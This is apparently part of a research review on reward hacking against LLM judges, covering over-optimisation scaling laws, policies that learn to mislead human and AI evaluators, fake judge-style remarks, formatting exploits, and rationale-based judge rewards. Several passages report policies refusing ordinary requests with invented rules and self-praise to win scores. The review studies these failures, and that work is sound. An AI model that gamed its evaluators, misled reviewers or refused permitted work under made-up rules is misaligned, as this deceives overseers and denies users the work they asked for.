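Here p is the policy's accuracy, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false acceptance rate). The policy can get more reward by giving more right answers, which raises p, or by writing text that makes the judge more lenient, which raises a and b.

The average acceptance rates from JUPE show that leniency toward explanations can raise a policy's reward more than perfect accuracy would. Without an explanation, the rate was 0.767 for correct answers (a) and 0.576 for incorrect ones (b). A chain of thought raised these to 0.883 and 0.714. A policy that is right half the time would therefore receive an average reward of 0.672 per answer without explanations and 0.799 with them, a gain of about 0.127. If it instead learned to answer every question correctly without giving explanations, it would receive 0.767,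 a gain of only about 0.096.

Explanations add more than perfect accuracy would for any policy that is right more than about 31% of the time. They add between 0.116 and 0.138 at every level of accuracy, whereas perfect accuracy adds 0.191 × (1 − p), where p is the policy's current accuracy, so that gain shrinks as the policy improves. Explanations are also much easier to learn than perfect accuracy.

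The calculation is only an illustration, because JUPE's judges were looking at images and the model that wrote the explanations had not been trained to win their approval. Under GRPO, adding explanations also gives a policy only a one-time gain. Once every response has an explanation, GRPO favours the explanations that win acceptance more often than the others.

On hard problems, that credit mostly goes to explanations of wrong answers. Raising b by one point adds 1 − p points to the reward, while raising a by one point adds p. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, making wrong answers more convincing raises the reward four times as much as making right answers more convincing by the same amount. Each extra right answer adds a − b to the reward, and in JUPE explanations narrowed that gap slightly. If a judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, improving accuracy would not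 raise the reward.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers had measured the damage from an imperfect reward before they looked at explanations in particular. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be optimised against such a reward before true quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard", or ground truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

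Two formulas fit the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy:

Best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The first term is the real improvement and the second is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises d only from about 1.4 to 2.4, which is one reason best-of-N can seem safer than reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it didn't produce a better policy at any given distance.

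*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the test with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, log M or K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Collecting more preference data is therefore a slow way to improve performance. If K is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would improve it by only about 41%.

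### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether what a policy learned from a reward model would mislead people. In their question-answering task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One run used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots' responses. In the programming task, a policy wrote Python programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because people who checked programs tended to write only a few simple tests.

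People then judged outputs from before and after training. For question answering, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval of question-answering outputs rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one. Approval of programs rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved in either task. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

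The policy had invented evidence before training too, but after training its inventions looked more relevant and its arguments no longer switched between answers. Its wrong programs became harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and evaluators mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. Under that reward, the question-answering policy's explanations often failed to convince anyone, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

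The paper presents its results as a side effect of ordinary training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for question answering was given the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish true claims about it from false ones, so a and b are nearly equal for equally well-argued answers, and there is almost no reward for accuracy.

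The policy lacked information too. The code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o, which could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full text, judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and it had little incentive to do so. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

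They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They had also made other changes, including using a newer model (Llama 3.1), adding reasoning before the answer, and labelling which quotations matched the passage. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed it again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy evidently needed the passage to learn the task. But unlike in the original set-up, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original fall.

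The reanalysis covers only the run with the general reward model, and it didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would wrongly accept the repaired policy's answers. In programming, the training code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that policy.

The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also pointed out that popular training software shortens long inputs, and stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The first point describes a real problem, but the paper doesn't mention the choice, and its readers would reasonably have assumed that the reward model could see the passage. Even a person with only three minutes can look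 up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

The results show that a policy can learn to persuade a judge that cannot see the evidence, and that this persuasion may then work on people who can see the evidence but have little time. Judges are in a similar position in many real tasks, such as when a rater scores a long research summary without having read the sources. The results don't show that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead people.

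### Judges that had the evidence

Access to the evidence doesn't always protect a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs. In that run, GPT-4o compared answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reference answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The same kind of judge also scored the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in its training. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

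The policy hadn't learned the facts. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve. The policy's responses had become longer, with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented context. Repeating the judgement five times gave almost the same result, so random variation in the verdicts wasn't the cause.

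To test the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o restructure the responses without changing their answers. The original model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When a different model did the restructuring, the original model's accuracy rose to 20.0%, while the trained policy's fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.0%. The policy had apparently already learned a style close to the one the judge scored highest. Su didn't report whether the restructured responses contained more reference answers, so some of the increase could have come from facts that the restructuring model added.

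Su then switched to a much shorter judging prompt, which asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no further reward hacking in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the new prompt, since the old one had failed in only one of 16 runs.

A judge can also have all the information it needs but lack the ability to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and written solution, so in principle it could have checked every step. The paper's remedy is debate. In the baseline runs used for comparison, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge's verdicts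 became less and less correlated with the truth.

The policy had learned to write with authority, take unjustified shortcuts, and declare problems flawed. It also inserted remarks written to look like the judge's commentary. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its responses by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Asking the policy to set out its solutions in numbered steps didn't help. Accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

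Accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, compared with 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. The decline after the peak matters more than the lower peak, because developers use a judge mainly when they have no answer key. They would see the reward rise but not the accuracy fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They defined a flaw's "exposure" as the expected number of rewards it earns per training step:

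exposure = responses per step × share that use the flaw × false acceptance rate for that flaw

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 61% of the time earns about 6.2 rewards. One that appears in 1% and works 90% of the time earns 2.3. The policy should therefore learn the less effective trick first.

The experiments used 14 types of empty response, such as stray symbols or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote these on its own, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data at different rates. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the type with the highest false acceptance rate came first in only six. In two further runs, a claim that the answer could be proved, with no working shown, beat a more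 common type because the judge accepted it about three times as often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to these problems, so GRPO gave each accepted response an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems, they accepted more than 60% of responses, and the advantage was less than 0.8. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare trick that works when the policy can't solve a problem, which is also when the formula for expected reward most favours persuasion.

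The formula from Lyu and colleagues suggests that a policy could easily begin learning to persuade judges with fluent explanations, though they didn't test these. Language models already write explanations for most answers, right or wrong, so a policy wouldn't have to discover persuasion by chance. If half of 256 responses were wrong and judges accepted 71% of those, as they did with chains of thought in JUPE, the policy would earn about 90 rewards per step for wrong answers. In the main runs, flaws that earned fewer than about two rewards per step never became common. The comparison is rough, since GRPO reinforces a kind of response only if it beats the group's average.

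A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time in an ordinary test, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had built it from a model that scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited that model in only one run. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the empty responses.

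### Agreement with a gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar mismatch on open-ended tasks such as essay writing, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard to score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b.

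Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each agreed with the gold standard on 738 examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then trained policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold standard to score the results.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
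| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | High gold-standard scores |
| 4B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.99 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on test examples didn't predict how highly the gold standard would rate the policies trained with that judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the six, but its policies scored well only with the judge that trained them. The 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement, yet the gold standard rated its policies highly. The test examples came from other models, so they didn't include the unusual responses that a policy learns to produce when it trains against a particular judge.

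The rubrics that the gold standard wrote for each prompt raised agreement but did not prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related problem even with stronger judges, which were harder to exploit. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. A policy can satisfy every item in a rubric and still get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

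High gold-standard scores didn't always mean good responses either. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with invented rules, and added an assessment praising its own response. In one example, it declined to write a short essay about good habits. Its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, as the judged accuracy did in Su's run, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

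These fabricated justifications also worked on judges not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put a small model that refused to write ahead of Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. The researchers also rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to target the strategy, but it still gave the refusals high scores. Policies trained from two other base models scored lower on the benchmark.

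The result exposes a weakness in Gao and colleagues' method, which detects over-optimisation as a gap between the training judge's score and the gold standard's. If the same text gets undeservedly high scores from both, the gap closes and the policy appears to have improved. Here only people reading the outputs noticed the problem. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so judges from several developers might have done better, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

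The imitation stage may have contributed to both the high scores and the deception. Without it, the 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard at 85.99, slightly more than the successful 4B judge, but the policies trained with it learned to score well only with that judge. Judges that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning passed on more of its criteria to the policies, and perhaps some of its weaknesses. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies hacked an 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote about 200, and the judge with the best results wrote nearly 1,000.

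## The judge's own reasons: rewarding right verdicts on right grounds

Developers usually train generative reward models with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches a human label and 0 otherwise. The judge's rationale doesn't affect this reward, so the judge can learn to reach right verdicts for bad reasons. Since late 2025, several groups have tried scoring the rationale as well. Their judges give more specific reasons, which agree more often with those of human experts, but the verdicts have improved less consistently.

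### Why an outcome reward misses bad reasons

A judge that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, ignoring ties, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose half of a judge's rationales are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other half are unsound and end in a guess. Sound rationales then produce right verdicts in 50% of all cases and lucky guesses do so in 25%, so one in three rewarded rationales is unsound, and GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a sound one. On a maths problem with 1,000 equally likely answers, the same calculation gives about one unsound rationale in every 1,000 rewarded.

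Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compare two responses and explain their choice, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether a judge's main arguments matched the experts'. Among right verdicts, the arguments did not match in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1, a generative reward model. On maths problems, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

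In one of the paper's examples, a judge compares two accounts of the French Revolution, describes both as factually correct, and picks the one with the better structure. The expert had picked the same account because the other contained historical errors. A judge's reasons can also differ from the expert's without being wrong, since the judge may identify a real flaw that the expert didn't mention.

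### Rationale consistency

In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities proposed a more detailed measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The paper describes judges that reach right verdicts for wrong reasons as showing "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, but the paper's use implies no hidden goal or intent to deceive.

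Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the human experts' reasons that a judge also gives. To make the reasons countable, they used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments in HelpSteer3 into separate items, each describing one specific problem with a response. GPT-5 also merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks, such as a bare statement that one response is better. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven items and checked 93 of the lists by hand. The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with an average of 4.4 human reasons per comparison.

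The judge has to list five reasons in order of importance before it gives its verdict. Another model then compares this list with the human one, in a procedure called MetaJudge. It gives each match between human reason i and judge's reason j a score sᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. A full match must identify the same problem with the same key evidence, while a vague or contradictory statement scores 0. Each reason can appear in only one match, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several human reasons. The score for a comparison is the highest total that any one-to-one matching π can achieve, divided by the number of human reasons, |R_h|:

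score = max over π of (Σ sᵢⱼ) / |R_h|

Rationale consistency is the average of this score over all comparisons. It is a form of recall, the information-retrieval measure of how many of the wanted items a search finds. Extra reasons don't lower recall, so the test fixes the number of reasons in the list.

The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The paper illustrates the difference with a request for adverts for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The experts preferred response B and noted that A uses hashtags, exceeds the limit and never names the product, while B leaves out the requested idea of playing in advance.

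Both models chose B. o3 gave three of the four reasons and scored 0.75. Its complaint about length was accurate, since two of A's four adverts run to about 120 characters. o3-mini gave none of the four reasons and scored 0. It credited B for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, without counting them, and praised B's emoji.

The choice of matching model made little difference. Scores from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost identical (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The measure is therefore stable, although both matching models could be making the same mistakes.

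### Turning matched reasons into a reward

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced recall with average precision, which also takes the order of the reasons into account. Precision at rank k, written P@k, is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human reason. Average precision adds up P@k at each rank where there is a match and divides the total by the number of human reasons:

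R_rationale = Σ P@k × I(k) / |R_h|

I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise. The final reward multiplies this by the outcome reward:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and two judges each matched three of them at different ranks.

| Rank | Judge 1 | P@k | Judge 2 | P@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match | 1/1 | No match | |
| 2 | No match | | No match | |
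| 3 | Match | 2/3 | Match | 1/3 |
| 4 | Match | 3/4 | Match | 2/4 |
| 5 | No match | | Match | 3/5 |

Both judges have a recall of 3/4, or 0.75. Judge 1's average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.60, while Judge 2's is (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.36. If a judge's verdict is right, its reward is its average precision. A wrong verdict earns 0 however good the reasons are, and so does a right verdict with no matching reasons.

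Suppose GRPO samples four responses from one judge. Two have right verdicts and the rationales above, and the other two have wrong verdicts. An outcome reward gives each right verdict an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The combined reward gives about +1.4 to the response with the better rationale, +0.5 to the one with the weaker rationale and −0.9 to each wrong verdict. When all four verdicts are right, the outcome reward gives every response an advantage of zero, but the combined reward can still favour the better rationales.

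Average precision penalises a judge for putting poor reasons first, but not for adding them at the end. If Judge 1 kept listing complaints and matched the fourth human reason at rank 20, its reward would rise by 0.05, and the 15 failed attempts in between would not reduce it. The five-reason limit doesn't apply during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they rewarded recall. Their judge learned to produce far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

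### Effects on the rationales

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 with either the outcome reward or the combined reward, keeping everything else the same. The table shows rationale consistency before and after training.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome reward | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The outcome reward trained the judge to agree with the experts' verdicts, but it made the judge's rationales less like theirs. The combined reward made the rationales more like the experts'. A smaller Qwen model matched the judge's rationales to the experts' during training, but DeepSeek-R1 did the matching for these results, so the gain can't have come only from exploiting the smaller model's quirks. Consistency rose by 0.121 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 on creative writing, which wasn't in the training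 data. On creative writing, the combined reward mainly prevented the decline that the outcome reward caused.

The paper calls this decline "rationale degeneration". Before training, 93.6% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence from the responses. After training with the outcome reward, only 45.4% did. The rest were vague, such as a claim that the code had a logical error or praise for a response being more detailed. After training with the combined reward, 98.7% cited specific evidence.

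Wang, Liu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in individual reasons. Under the outcome reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, and the share that concerned only style rose from 3.8% to 26.2%. Under the combined reward, these shares fell to 0.05% and 3.0%.

The two judges were right almost equally often during training. The judge trained on outcomes could stop checking evidence without losing reward, so vague reasons became more common. This weakens one of the main arguments for generative reward models, that people can inspect their reasons. Training on verdicts alone can make those reasons less informative while the judge appears to improve.

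### Effects on the verdicts

The combined reward improved verdicts on two public benchmarks for judges.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Combined | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Combined | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The larger model gained 2.2 and 6.3 points, which the paper's text rounds up to 3% and 7%. Its accuracy on JudgeBench's coding questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but its maths accuracy stayed the same on JudgeBench and fell slightly on RM-Bench.

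The researchers then used the two larger judges to train policies from the same starting model and compared them on Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the starting model scored 41.1%, the policy trained with the outcome-only judge 62.0%, and the one trained with the combined-reward judge 69.1%. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the two trained policies overlapped. The creative-writing result is hard to interpret because a language model also judges Arena-Hard and, as described earlier, a small policy that refused requests and invented justifications did extremely well on the benchmark's creative-writing part.

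Rewarding matched reasons alone, without regard to the verdict, failed. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own rationale, in 7.8% of cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them:

R = λ × R_rationale + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

With the sum at λ = 0.8, the judge averaged 85.5% on the two benchmarks, slightly more than the 84.6% with the product. But its rationale contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the product. Under the sum, a judge can earn most of the reward by listing the faults that experts usually mention, and the rest separately by picking the right response.

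The sum provides mixed evidence on whether better reasons lead to better verdicts. Scores rose as the reasons got more weight, from 81.8% at λ = 0.2 to 83.1% at 0.5 and 85.5% at 0.8. But the judge with the best scores also contradicted itself most often, and in those cases its verdict can't have followed from its stated reasons. The researchers chose the product because they wanted the verdict and reasons to agree, and gave up about a point of benchmark accuracy for it.

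### Learning from fewer human critiques

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues developed a method called RM-NLHF, published a month before rationale consistency, that needs them for only part of the data. A judge with a wrong verdict gets 0. A judge with a right verdict gets

R = 1 + λ × R_process

where λ is at most 1. R_process is 1 if the judge's main arguments are similar enough to the human ones (an F1 score above 0.5) and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with poor reasons therefore still earns 1, whereas it can earn nothing under the product rule.

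For comparisons without human critiques, a second reward model predicts what the score would be. It had to keep learning alongside the judge, because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Simply rewarding critiques where human ones existed, and outcomes elsewhere, worked worse than rewarding outcomes throughout.

The reward for critiques raised a 7B judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) A better test is best-of-N on programming problems, where running the code shows whether the judge picked a working program. The policy solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+ on its own. The success rate fell to 75.0% when a judge trained only on outcomes chose among eight samples, but rose to 86.0% when the RM-NLHF judge chose. On maths problems the two judges were much closer, at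 66.0% and 67.6%.

The RM-NLHF judge also learned to exploit its reward. In long training runs, it repeated the same criticism many times, which raised its reward for critiques while its verdicts got worse. This stopped when the researchers added a check for repetition to the instructions for the model that compared the critiques.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested both methods against a newer one of their own in October 2026. In EnGRICH, one model learns from human critiques to write a list of key points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores

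q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and a right verdict earns 1 + λq. With four key points, a critique that matches two, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the last point instead of getting it wrong would raise the score to 4/6, or 0.67, so the judge does better to leave out a point than to misstate it. If all of the judge's attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, it gets to revise one of them after seeing which points it missed.

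The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two judges.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat the outcome reward. Rationale consistency was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques, which limited it to 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples, yet it nearly matched the outcome reward. Li and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Still, the large gains reported in the original rationale consistency paper evidently depend on the models, data or benchmarks.

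EnGRICH's results also show that a judge's critiques can become more like human ones while its verdicts become less accurate. When the researchers removed the reward for critiques from the Gemma judge but still let it revise failed attempts, its average accuracy fell to 68.2%. When they kept the reward but stopped updating the model that wrote the key points, accuracy fell further, to 66.7%, below the 67.4% achieved with the outcome reward. Yet the critiques in the second case agreed more with human ones than those in the first (an F1 score of 16.4 compared with 15.0).

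Li and colleagues then trained policies with each Gemma judge. On IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, the policy scored 84.8% before training. The score fell slightly, to between 83.6% and 84.1%, after training with the outcome-only, rationale-consistency and RM-NLHF judges, and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. Because programs check the responses, this gain can't come from persuading another judge.

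### Checking whether the stated flaws exist

Comparing a judge's rationale with a human one rewards the judge for finding known problems but does little to stop it from inventing others. Average precision doesn't penalize an invented flaw that comes after the last match. EnGRICH counts only errors about its key points, so it doesn't penalize invented flaws on any other subject.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to penalise invented flaws directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier describes any problems it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. If s is the score from a human expert and s′ is the verifier's, the initial reward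 was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. A verifier could earn at least half of the maximum reward by giving every proof 0.5 without reading it. It could also earn full reward for a false analysis. Suppose a proof fails at its third step, so the expert gives it 0. If the verifier misses that error, invents one in the seventh step and gives the proof 0, the verifier still gets a reward of 1.

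To prevent this, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier checks whether the problems that the verifier describes exist and whether they justify its score. Its own grade, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

If the meta-verifier catches the invented mistake in the seventh step and gives the analysis 0, the verifier gets nothing for its correct score.

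With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its grades were part of the reward. Training normally raises the score it optimises whether or not true quality improves, as Gao and colleagues showed, so new grades from experts would have been stronger evidence. Even if the analyses did become more truthful, the verifier's accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same.

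More truthful analyses could still be useful, because a policy can use them to repair a proof. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked the policy to write a proof and then assess it, the policy tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

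R_Y, written s in the second formula, is the verifier's score for the proof. The policy gives itself the score s′, and R_meta is the grade for its written self-assessment. The table shows the reward in several cases, assuming the correct format and the highest grade for the self-assessment.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
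| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, reporting the failure earns 0.24 more than claiming that the proof is correct, but a correct proof earns much more than either. The policy therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't quite the same as honesty: if the policy detects a flaw that the verifier would miss, it earns more by calling the proof correct.

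The same limitation applies to the labels for later rounds of training, which came from the models instead of experts. The system analysed each new proof several times and used the meta-verifier's method to confirm any problems. It gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real problem. Repeated analyses can catch errors that a single one would miss, but if the verifier never notices a flaw, the next round trains on a wrong label. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

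Experts graded the finished system's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. For the problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that the whole approach works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The system also used a great deal of computation, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof.

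### Whether the graded reasons are true, and whether they matter

Agreement with human experts is only an indirect sign that a reason is true. In one example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user wants to stop futurize, a program that converts old Python code, from adding certain import lines, and each response recommends a different command-line option. In their list of reasons, the human experts object both that the first response's option doesn't exist and that it disables all imports, but these objections can't both be true.

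The judge trained with the combined reward scored 0.75 on this example, but the matches are questionable. MetaJudge matched the judge's claim that the first option exists but does something else with a claim that it doesn't exist. It also matched the claim that the second option is a fabrication with a complaint that the option lacks official documentation, and a remark about warning users with the complaint about disabling all imports. MetaJudge's instructions require a score of 0 for contradictory reasons, so the matching model evidently didn't always follow them. The example shows that a judge can earn a high score with reasons that conflict with the experts' reasons, some of which conflict with each other, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

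Grading a rationale is harder still without a human one for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or flawed. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the differences are large. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no human analysis for comparison, but it learned from experts' grades and works in mathematics, where a reader can often determine whether a stated error exists.

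Even a true reason may not have led to the verdict. A judge could choose a response for its formatting and then list the real errors in the other one. Its reasons would match the experts', its verdict would be right, and the two would agree, so it would earn full reward. The low rate of contradictions under the product rule therefore doesn't show that the judge used its reasons. To test this, researchers could replace the rationale with one that favours the other response and let the judge continue to a verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, the rationale probably had little influence on it.

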